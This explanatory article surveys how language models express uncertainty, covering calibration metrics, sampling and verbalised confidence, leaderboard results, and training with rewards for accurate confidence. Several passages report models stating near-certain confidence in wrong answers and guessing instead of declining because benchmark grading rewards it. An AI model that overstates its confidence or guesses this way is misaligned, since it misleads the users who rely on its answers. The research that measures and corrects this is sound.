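# How language models express uncertainty: hedging words, statistical guarantees and what users need

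## What calibrated uncertainty means for a language model

A large language model is a program that answers questions and writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its wrong answers tend to read as fluently as its right ones, so readers can't easily tell from the prose which answers to check. In March 2025 the Columbia Journalism Review asked several chatbots to identify news articles from short extracts. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) recounts that ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time in this test, hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

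Researchers studying uncertainty in language models look for a way to signal how likely each answer is to be right. The model can state this signal in its text, or developers can use a statistical procedure to remove doubtful statements before the user sees them. Stated confidence is usually tested for calibration. If a model is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

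### From token probabilities to claims

Language models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From the question and whatever text already follows it, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Because of the draw, the same question can produce different answers on different runs. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

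P(string | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

The product of a string's token probabilities is an unreliable measure of the model's confidence in what the string asserts, partly because it shrinks as the string gets longer. If every token has probability 0.8, a sentence of ten tokens has probability 0.11 and a sentence of twenty has 0.01, although the longer sentence may be no more doubtful.

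The other obstacle is paraphrase, since a true claim can be worded in many ways and the probability is divided among them. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, illustrate this with the capital of France. Suppose a model gives "Paris" probability 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, so most of the probability is split between two conflicting answers. Now suppose the strings are "Paris" at 0.5, "It's Paris" at 0.4 and "London" at 0.1. The probabilities are the same, but the first two strings now have the same meaning, with a combined probability of 0.9. Entropy, a standard measure of how widely a distribution spreads, is 0.94 in both cases when calculated over strings. When calculated over meanings, it is still 0.94 in the first case but only 0.33 in the second.

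Adding up the probabilities of all the paraphrases of an answer is feasible when the answer is a capital city. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that for a complex claim, the set of paraphrases is vast and hard to delimit. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the whole answer is a single token (A, B, C or D).

Even the summed figure of 0.9 is only the probability that the model will answer Paris. A model that has learned a common misconception from its training text can repeat it with a probability near 1. Researchers have to test the model on questions with known answers to find out whether answers with a probability of 0.9 are right nine times in ten.

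### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the formal definition that later work on language models took over. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1,

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p.

Calibration describes a model's answers over a distribution of questions. A single answer about the capital of Australia is either right or wrong, but if the model is calibrated, 80% of the answers it labels with 80% confidence are right. Because this depends on the questions, a model can be well calibrated on trivia and poorly calibrated on arithmetic.

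With finitely many answers nobody can check every value of p, so researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, for example 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. In each bin they compare the share of correct answers with the average confidence. The binned calibration error, usually known as expected calibration error or ECE, is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

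Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Lin and colleagues put equal numbers of answers in each bin. The same data can therefore yield different calibration scores in different papers.

Errors can also cancel inside a bin. Suppose a model gives half the answers in a 60–80% bin 65% confidence and gets 75% of them right, then gives the other half 75% confidence and gets 65% right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the measured error is zero. Sampling noise inflates the measured error instead, because chance gaps between confidence and accuracy count as error even for a perfectly calibrated model. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by using invented cases with known probabilities, such as a memo about a journal submission whose chance of acceptance is set at exactly 0.860. This allows a model's stated probability to be compared with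 the true one in each case, which isn't possible for real questions because their true probabilities are unknown.

The Brier score needs no bins. Brier (1950) proposed it for weather forecasting in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence in each answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better.

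A formula that grades a stated probability against the outcome is a scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their true probability, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The Brier score is strictly proper, which a line of algebra confirms. Let an answer have a chance p of being right, and let the model state q. The expected score is

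p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on q, so the score is lowest only at q = p. The plain distance between confidence and outcome lacks this property. If p is 0.7, stating 70% gives an expected distance of 0.42 and stating 100% gives 0.30, so exaggeration improves the score. Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, is another strictly proper rule. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, minimises log loss token by token.

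Separating right answers from wrong ones is yet another ability, usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the confidence separates right from wrong answers no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

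### A worked example

In this example, a model gets 70 of 100 questions right. It correctly answers 54 of the 60 questions that are easy for it and 16 of the 40 that are hard. The table compares different ways of assigning confidence to these answers.

| Stated confidence | Binned calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% on the easy 60, 40% on the hard 40 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
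| 99% on the easy 60, 80% on the hard 40 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.79 |

With 70% confidence on every answer, each right answer adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the Brier total and each wrong one adds 0.7² = 0.49. With 70 right and 30 wrong, the total is 21, or 0.21 per answer. With 90% confidence on the easy questions and 40% on the hard ones, the easy questions add 54 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81 = 5.4 and the hard ones add 16 × 0.36 + 24 × 0.16 = 9.6. The total is then 15, or 0.15 per answer.

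Labeling each answer 90% or 40% and labeling every answer 70% are both perfectly calibrated here, but the separate labels are much more useful to a reader who has time to check only 40 of the 100 answers. With 90% and 40% labels, the reader checks the 40 doubtful answers and leaves 6 errors among the other 60. With a flat 70%, the reader has to pick at random and leaves 18 errors on average. Dai and colleagues state that a forecaster that reports the base rate everywhere is calibrated overall, but not necessarily within any particular group. Here the flat 70% is 20 points too low on the easy questions and 30 points too high on the hard ones.

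The overconfident labels in the last row sort the answers exactly as well as the calibrated pair, but their Brier score is worse than that of the flat 70%. A developer with enough graded answers can easily fix this by replacing 99% with 90% and 80% with 40%, a correction that Guo and colleagues call histogram binning. Relabelling can't make the flat 70% more useful, because every answer would still get the same number. A low calibration error alone is therefore weak evidence that a confidence is useful, and it should be reported with an AUROC or a Brier score.

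### Estimating confidence by repeated sampling

Many commercial models return only text, so an outsider cannot see the token probabilities but can still estimate the model's confidence by asking the same question many times. If 8 of 10 answers agree in meaning, the estimated confidence is 0.8. This is an estimate of the model's intrinsic confidence, its own certainty in an assertion as opposed to the certainty that the wording conveys. Ten answers give a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 0.13 when the true share is 0.8. Fifty answers reduce the error to about 0.06 but cost five times as much.

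The difficult step is deciding which answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, as judged by a second language model. They then compute the entropy over the groups. One version of the method only counts the answers in each group, so it works without access to probabilities. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model might name the right variant of a protein on one run and a wrong variant on the next, which is a sign that it is guessing. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, with ten samples per question, entropy over meanings reached an AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy over strings. The models (LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral) are now old. The grouping also makes mistakes. In one case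 it counted "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers, which made the model look uncertain when it was not.

An AUROC of 0.79 shows that agreement helps to sort answers, but not whether the share of agreeing answers is calibrated. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, with more than 650 experiments on trivia, factual questions and mathematics. They drew 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the share of the largest group with how often that group was right. Models that had only been pretrained, even small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly. The proposed explanation is that pretraining minimizes log loss. If a model put 70% of its probability on answers that were right 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from them would reduce the loss, and pretraining should already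 have found such an easy improvement.

That argument requires the model to have a good estimate of its own spread of answers before it writes the first token. Step-by-step reasoning breaks this condition because the model reaches its answer only at the end. On grade-school mathematics, pretrained models that reasoned first were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right but made up well under 100% of the samples. The later training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot often left models overconfident instead. The assistants people use have all gone through such training, so nobody can assume that their sampled confidence is calibrated without testing it.

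Agreement between a model's answers is also misleading when the model makes the same mistake every time. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of GPT-4 repeating one incorrect response to the same query, and Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not help with errors the model learned from its training data. Other methods that use only the output have not replaced sampling. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026), Wang and Zhang compared 24 of them on four models and found that none was best throughout, although combinations of several signals did well under most conditions.

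### Missing knowledge and ambiguous questions

A model can be uncertain because it lacks a fact, or because the question has no single answer. Statisticians call the first kind epistemic uncertainty, which more information can reduce, and the second aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the input. Ulmer and colleagues give the ambiguous sentence "she didn't make it", which could mean that she failed to finish a race or that someone else made a vase. In conversation, the user can say which meaning they had in mind, so the textbook label "irreducible" fits aleatoric uncertainty poorly.

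The distinction matters because a model that lacks a fact should look it up or decline to answer, while a model facing an ambiguous question should ask what the user means. A single confidence figure does not show which case applies. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests how hard it is to tell these cases apart, using 539 questions written in three matched versions. The first version has exactly one right answer. The second accepts any of several, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out the context that fixes what the question is about, so the only good response is to ask for clarification. The paper tests 16 methods on five models, including GPT-4.1, and scores how well each method ranks good responses above bad ones, with 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one.

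Every method did worse, on average, when missing knowledge was not the only source of uncertainty. Entropy over meanings scored 0.589 on single-answer questions, 0.429 on those with several valid answers and 0.444 on a mixture of clear and ambiguous ones. The models' stated confidence fell further, from 0.611 on single-answer questions to 0.262 on those with several valid answers and 0.422 on the mixture. A few methods improved slightly on two of the smaller models when several answers were valid. The same decline appeared in a more limited test on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6.

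Agreement between samples can make a model's answers look too uncertain or too certain. When four answers are equally good, a model that has learned all of them may give each a quarter of its probability, so its samples disagree as much as if it had learned none of them. When a question is ambiguous, models usually settle on one reading and answer it consistently, so agreement is high even though doubt is warranted. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that a 2025 proof guarantees that agreement tracks missing knowledge only for questions with no ambiguity.

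### Two approaches

A language model can convey uncertainty to the user in words. It can write its confidence as a number ("80%") or a level ("high"), which researchers call verbalised confidence. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to do this. A model can also hedge an assertion with a phrase such as "I think" or "probably". Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) examined whether such hedges match the model's intrinsic confidence.

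The other way is to guarantee an error rate. Software splits a long answer into separately checkable claims, scores each one and deletes those below a threshold. A statistical method called conformal prediction sets the threshold from past examples that people have marked as right or wrong, so that the claims left in a new answer are all correct with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) applied the method to language models and called it conformal factuality.

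Statisticians call those marked examples the calibration set, and conformal prediction uses them to compute a threshold. The name can be confusing because stated confidences are called calibrated when they match how often the answers are right. The scores compared with that threshold need not be calibrated in this sense, and the user may never see a confidence. Wang and Zhang also use "calibration set" for labelled examples that help translate phrases like "I am not very sure" into numbers, and those examples do serve to calibrate confidences.

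## Asking a model how confident it is

The easiest way to get a confidence estimate from a language model is to ask for one, which takes a few extra tokens and works even when the developer hides the token probabilities. But a model can write "90%" after a wrong answer as easily as after a right one, so researchers score stated confidences against whether the answers were correct, as they would any other forecast.

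### Teaching GPT-3 to state its confidence

As far as Lin and colleagues knew in 2022, nobody had yet shown that a language model could state calibrated confidence in its own answers. They used the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and CalibratedMath, their set of 21 arithmetic tasks such as addition, rounding, finding remainders and naming a prime below a given number. Most tasks have several levels, which differ in the number of digits and the way the numbers are written. It helped that GPT-3 did much better on some levels than on others. GPT-3 was also far worse at arithmetic than people are, so it could not be well calibrated by copying how sure people sound about sums.

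The training labels came from GPT-3's own results. For each level of the addition and subtraction tasks, the researchers gave GPT-3 a sample of 100 questions. If it got 44 right, all 100 answers were labeled 44%, including the wrong ones. This produced about 10,000 examples, each with a question, an answer and a confidence. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3, which means they continued its training on these examples. They stopped after about 2,700, when further training no longer improved the scores on individual questions. The labels are crude. Even "10 × 10 = 100" would get a low confidence, because GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong.

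The tests used two other kinds of problem. The first had many right answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208". GPT-3's median accuracy on these was 65%, compared with 21% on the training problems, so confidences that stayed at the training level would be much too low. The second kind, multiplication and division, was slightly harder than the training problems.

Lin and colleagues compared the stated percentages with two measures taken from token probabilities. The first was the probability GPT-3 gave to its answer, adjusted for length. For the second, they added "True/false" after the answer, trained GPT-3 on answers marked right or wrong, and used the probability it gave to "True". They also included a constant guess, the single percentage that scored best on the training problems. In the table, squared error is the Brier score multiplied by 100, and calibration error is in percentage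 points.

| Source of confidence | Squared error, many right answers | Calibration error, many right answers | Squared error, multiplication and division | Calibration error, multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Probability of the answer | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Probability of "True" | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
| Constant guess | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

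On questions with many right answers, the stated percentages were clearly the best. But the comparison puts the probability of the answer at a disadvantage, because a model that can produce dozens of suitable primes divides its probability among them. The probability of "True" does not have this problem, but it still did badly. Lin and colleagues think this was because they had no good way to stop training the model for this measure before it overfitted, or fitted the training problems too closely. On multiplication and division, both probability measures beat the stated percentages, which did no better than a constant guess.

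A stricter standard is a constant guess equal to the actual accuracy, which would require knowing that accuracy in advance. The squared error of any constant guess is the squared gap between the guess and the actual accuracy, plus a remainder that no constant can avoid. On the questions with many right answers, the gap was 31.1 percentage points, which accounts for 9.7 of the constant guess's 34.1. Guessing the actual accuracy would therefore have scored 24.4, and the stated percentages beat that by 2.4. On multiplication and division, the same calculation gives 14.6, and the stated percentages were worse by 0.9.

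GPT-3 might simply have learned that long numbers are hard. To check this, Lin and colleagues trained a simple statistical model using only the number of digits, the operation and the number format, and compared it with a version of GPT-3 that stated one of five confidence levels instead of a percentage. On multiplication and division, GPT-3 had a clearly lower squared error than the simple model (12.7 against 17.7). On questions with many right answers, their squared errors were almost equal (29.0 and 29.7), although GPT-3 had the lower calibration error (24.0 against 31.2).

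The results also depended on the choice of training problems. When GPT-3 was trained on multiplication and division instead, its squared error on questions with many right answers rose from 22.0 to 36.3, not far below the 40.1 from guessing the same confidence every time. Confidences above 50% were rare in that training data, and GPT-3 seemed to write only percentages that appeared there.

So a model can learn to state confidences that remain informative on new kinds of problem, though they can become much less calibrated there. The training and test questions were all short arithmetic problems in the same format, so it is unclear whether the skill would carry over to history or medicine. Without fine-tuning, GPT-3 stated poorly calibrated confidences when its prompt contained only a few examples, but with 50 examples its calibration came close to that of the fine-tuned version.

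### Prompts and calculations

Chat models follow instructions, so a developer can ask them to state their confidence without training them further. Two papers from 2023 set the pattern: *Just Ask for Calibration* by Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, and *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* by Xiong, Hu and colleagues. The models they tested are several generations old, but Wang and Zhang still used both papers' basic prompts as starting points in 2026.

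The simplest method is to prompt the model for a number. In Xiong and colleagues' version, the model reasons step by step, gives its answer and then states the probability that the answer is right. Tian and colleagues asked for several candidate answers, each with a probability. This makes the model consider alternatives before giving a number, but the probabilities may not add up to 1. A 2025 variant requires them to add up to 1 and includes the option "None of the above". Asked for a capital city, the model might write Paris 0.62, London 0.18, Berlin 0.05 and none of the above 0.15.

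A method called DiNCo makes a similar correction afterwards. Suppose a model gives its answer a confidence of 0.9, but also gives 0.8 and 0.7 to two distinct alternatives that contradict it. The three cannot all be right, so DiNCo divides 0.9 by the total of 2.4 to get 0.375. It then averages this with a score for how well the model's repeated answers agree. If that score is 0.8, the final confidence is about 0.59.

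In self-checking, the model is given its own answer and labels it correct, incorrect or not sure. BSDetector, one of the methods in the comparison, scores these labels 1, 0 and 0.5. Its confidence value is a weighted average of this score, with a weight of 0.3, and the agreement among repeated answers, with a weight of 0.7. If the agreement score is 0.8 and the label is "not sure", the confidence is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71.

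Developers can also ask the same question several times, group the answers by meaning and pick the group with the highest average stated confidence. SteerConf varies the prompt from cautious to bold, on the theory that a well-founded confidence should not change much. For example, five prompts might produce confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, with four of the five answers agreeing. SteerConf multiplies the mean, 0.7, by 0.83 because the confidences vary and by 0.8 because one answer differs, which gives 0.47.

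To test the calibration of a model that hedges in words, researchers first have to turn the words into numbers. They can use a fixed list, which might count "I am not very sure" as 0.3, or have another language model judge the phrase in context. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to do this, using ratings that paid volunteers gave to thousands of sentences on a scale from 0 to 100. On new sentences, its predictions typically missed the average rating by about 7 points, while GPT-5 missed by about 14 when asked for a number. These errors would be larger if measured against the ratings of ordinary readers, because Tao and colleagues kept only the 12,762 of 50,000 ratings that lay close to the average for each level of confidence, which removed much of the disagreement between people.

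### Comparing the methods

Wang and Zhang ran their comparison on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. Three of the four datasets had open questions: general trivia (TriviaQA), questions that need several facts combined (HotpotQA) and questions asked in a conversation about a text (CoQA). The fourth, TruthfulQA, had multiple-choice questions that target common misconceptions. Each model answered 500 questions from each dataset, and methods that combine repeated answers generally used five. GPT-5.1 graded the answers to the open questions.

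The table gives averages over the three open datasets and four models for the methods that rely on stated confidence. Answer accuracy hardly differed between these methods, so the scores mostly reflect the quality of the stated confidence.

| Way of asking | AUROC, one answer | Calibration error, one answer | AUROC, five answers | Calibration error, five answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare number after reasoning | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
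| Two candidates with probabilities | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| Candidates and "None of the above" | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| Phrases mapped to numbers | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.15 |

Asking a model for rival answers helps, as does asking it five times. With "None of the above" as an option, a single reply separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as entropy over meanings, which needs several samples and reached an AUROC of 0.76. The best method that used only agreement between answers reached 0.78. Confidence expressed in phrases ranked last in every column of the table. Among methods that combine different signals, SteerConf had an AUROC of 0.83 and DiNCo 0.82, but their calibration errors (0.16 and 0.13) were higher than the 0.09 in the table. Adding more models brought no clear gain. When several instances of a model discussed their answers, the majority could persuade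 the others to accept a wrong answer, and AUROC was only 0.79.

The averages hide large differences between datasets. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B got 26% of the questions right and had a calibration error of 0.64 when asked for a bare number, so it must have stated about 90% confidence on average. The prompt with "None of the above" reduced the error to 0.20. On CoQA, by contrast, GPT-5-mini got 96% right, and its bare numbers had a calibration error of only 0.01. Averaging five answers raised the error to 0.11, probably because an occasional odd answer pulled the combined confidence down. SteerConf raised it to 0.44, and Wang and Zhang suspect that GPT-5-mini reacted too strongly to the prompt that urged the most caution. A developer therefore can't assume that a method with a good average score will suit a particular model.

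On TruthfulQA, agreement between samples was much less useful. Entropy over meanings had an AUROC of 0.69, while a bare number in a single reply reached 0.76 and two candidate answers with probabilities reached 0.80. These results suggest that, when asked, a model can state somewhat lower confidence in a misconception even if it repeats that misconception every time. The best methods reached 0.86 and were built for multiple choice, such as asking the model to argue for each option before it states its confidence.

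### Calibration of the leading models

GPT-5-mini was a small model even when it was new, and leading models have improved since. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions on which each model gives an answer and a confidence. Scale Labs' leaderboard for the benchmark reports accuracy and root-mean-square calibration error. This error is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count for more than in the binned error used so far. In December 2026 the most accurate entry scored 54.8% with a calibration error of 39 points, and the runner-up scored 46.5% with an error of 20. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists February 2026 results for several named models.

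| Entry | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate, December 2026 | 54.8% | 39 | 94% |
| Second most accurate, December 2026 | 46.5% | 20 | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, February 2026 | 45.9% | 50 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 34.4% | 46 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Pro, February 2026 | 31.6% | 49 | 81% |
| Kimi K2.5, February 2026 | 24.4% | 67 | 91% |

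The last column is the sum of accuracy and calibration error. A model's average confidence can't exceed this sum, because the average gap between confidence and accuracy is never larger than the root-mean-square gap. This helps separate better calibration from better answers. When the benchmark first appeared, models typically got less than 10% right and had errors above 80 points. A model that always stated 94% would have seen its error fall from 84 to 39 just by raising its accuracy from 10% to 55%. The improvement at the top of the leaderboard could have come largely from better answers in this way, but the runner-up must have stated much lower confidences to reach an error of 20.

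These errors probably overstate how badly calibrated the models are in ordinary use. Scale Labs and its partner, the Center for AI Safety, accepted questions for review only if leading models of the time failed them or, on multiple choice, did no better than chance. A model that is calibrated on questions in general will look overconfident on questions chosen because similar models got them wrong. Some of the official answers may also be wrong, in which case a confident correct answer counts as a confident error. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and the benchmark's team partly reproduced the finding.

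Other benchmarks record whether a model declines questions it can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly, with no penalty for declining. An answer with a probability p of being right adds p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so answering raises the expected score only if p is above 50%. The score therefore rewards a model for judging whether its chance of being right is above 50%, but not for distinguishing a 60% chance from a 95% chance.

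In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference means it got about 12% of the questions wrong, so it must have declined or only partly answered the remaining 9%. When it gave a complete answer, it was right about 87% of the time. Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. This works out to roughly 57% for Fable 5.2, while Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest published rate, at 4%.

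A model can easily achieve a low hallucination rate by often declining to answer. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, came third with 8%, and a model that declined every question would score 0% but be useless. Fable 5.2's rate is higher partly because it answered so many questions correctly that few remained on which it could decline. The hallucination rate suits users for whom any wrong answer is a serious problem, while the net score suits those who want as many right answers as possible and can tolerate some errors.

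Scores on this test have risen fast. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November of that year, the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results from April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 33. GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly, 57%, but it got 37% wrong, so its net score was only 20. By about September, GPT-6 Astra led *AA-Omniscience* with 44. Fable 5.2 has since scored 67, but that score is not directly comparable, because in October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. That change lowered most models' scores, so it can't explain the rise.

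### Whether stated confidence is only more text

Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (September 2026) argue in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* that a stated confidence is just more generated text, an objection that applies to all of these methods. In their view, a model learns the wording of confidence from its training text but not how often that wording is justified. They conclude that calibration has to come from outside the model, for example from a correction based on graded answers. All three are affiliated with the company Duo Dimensio and propose a different type of model, trained directly on numerical records.

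A model's stated confidence is generated text, but it can still help predict whether the answer is right. In Wang and Zhang's comparison, when models gave their confidence as a bare number in a single reply, AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.83 across all 12 combinations of model and open dataset. If models merely imitated the way people sound, their confidences would have little to do with which of their own answers were wrong, and AUROC would be close to 0.5.

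A model could still do fairly well by imitation if it had learned which questions people tend to get wrong. Imitation would work less well in Lin and colleagues' experiment, because GPT-3's difficulties with arithmetic differed from people's. In one version, they replaced the labels "lowest" to "highest" with five arbitrary names, such as "john" and "sam", and GPT-3 did very slightly better. People don't use "john" to express doubt, so GPT-3 must have learned from its training examples to link each name to a level of accuracy. It may have done so by relying more on the type of problem than on any sign of a mistake in a particular sum.

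The evidence is weaker for some other models. Tao and colleagues tested stated numbers on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that many models answer badly. GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.72, but Claude Sonnet 4 had 0.49, so its numbers were no better than chance at separating right from wrong answers. When the prompt told Claude Sonnet 4 to hedge when unsure, its AUROC rose to 0.82 and its calibration error fell from 0.49 to 0.20. The model evidently had useful information about its own errors that it did not express in the numbers. Some of the gain in AUROC may come from questions it declined to answer, which Tao and colleagues counted as zero confidence. The same instruction did little for GPT-5, whose hedges had an AUROC of only 0.53.

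Vandeventer and colleagues have a better case on the level of confidence. Qwen3-4B's 90% confidence on questions it mostly got wrong fits the kind of failure they describe, as do the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Kimi K2.5 on *Humanity's Last Exam*. But a better prompt can remove part of the error without any graded answers, as "None of the above" did. They also write that a model trained to continue text will not decline to answer by default. The Gemini 4 models show that developers can still get a model to decline in nearly all the cases where it would otherwise be wrong.

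A developer who has graded answers can correct the overall level of a model's stated confidence by histogram binning, but the correction holds only while users ask similar questions. In Lin and colleagues' data, a confidence set to the average accuracy on addition and subtraction problems was 31 points too low on questions with many right answers, and a developer could not have predicted this from the training problems.

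## Why models overstate their confidence and how training corrects it

A developer can train a model to state its confidence more accurately instead of correcting it afterwards, and it helps to know why earlier training made the model overconfident. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) puts much of the blame on how developers test their models.

### Tests that reward guessing

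Their account starts with pretraining. Even if the training text contained no errors, a pretrained model would make some, because certain facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern. A method due to Alan Turing estimates how many facts remain unseen from the share seen exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It could avoid these errors by always writing "I don't know", but pretraining rewards output that matches the training text, and this answer would not.

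Later training could teach the model to decline when it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmark grading discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing scores higher on average than declining, however unsure the model is. Developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks, so they end up with models that guess. If two models know the same facts, one that always guesses will rank higher than one that declines when unsure, even though it gives users more false answers.

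Kalai and colleagues support the premise about grading with a review of ten widely used benchmarks, including *Humanity's Last Exam*. Nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers on a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" may still score below a passable answer that contains invented facts. The premise about developers has less evidence, since the paper reports no experiment that changes the grading and measures the effect on a model. However, the usual reward for training models to reason also gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so it encourages guessing directly, whatever developers do about leaderboards.

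The proposed remedy is to charge for wrong answers and to tell the model the price. Each question states a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.5 a wrong answer costs 1 point, as in Artificial Analysis' net score. At 0.75 it costs 3 (the paper misprints this as 2), and at 0.9 it costs 9. An answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth 0.6 points at the lowest of these thresholds and 0.2 at the middle one, but at the highest it loses 1 point on average, so the model should decline.

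No single model can be best in general if a benchmark doesn't state its penalty for wrong answers, because the right amount of caution depends on that penalty. If each question states a confidence threshold t, one model can do best at every threshold by answering only when its confidence exceeds t. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. Testers can check it without asking the model for a percentage, by comparing accuracy and error rates at several thresholds. Kalai and colleagues recommend adding thresholds to the main benchmarks, arguing that a few specialised hallucination tests cannot outweigh the many tests that reward guessing.

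This argument explains why models guess when they could decline, but not why they then state 95% confidence in the guess. Under ordinary grading, an answer labelled 10% gets the same score as the same answer labelled 100%, so grading neither raises the stated confidence nor limits it.

### What later training does to confidence

Preference training, in which people or models compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer, seems to raise the model's confidence. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) cites Zhou and colleagues (2024), who found that models trained this way were worse calibrated than pretrained ones and traced this to preference data that penalised hedging. OpenAI found a similar pattern in GPT-4, whose token probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

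Some of this damage is easy to fix. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) notes that simply rescaling the probabilities corrects it on multiple-choice questions. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found that after preference training, a model's stated confidence could be better calibrated than its token probabilities, though it was still too high.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested how this affects stated confidence when the score depends only on correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third with only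 one and a third with neither.

On test questions with both paragraphs present, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% and calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37. The drop in calibration error came entirely from better answers. Because the model erred toward overconfidence, its average confidence was roughly its accuracy plus its calibration error, or about 93% before training and 100% afterwards. The trained model's AUROC was 0.50, so its confidences did not separate right answers from wrong ones. On six other datasets, where accuracy barely changed, calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. Only answers were rewarded, and the model was never asked for a confidence during training, so this near-certainty was a side effect.

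### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues then changed the reward. The model writes an answer and a confidence q, and its reward is 1 or 0 for correctness minus the squared error of the confidence. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected squared error is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), as for any Brier score, so the expected reward is

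p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

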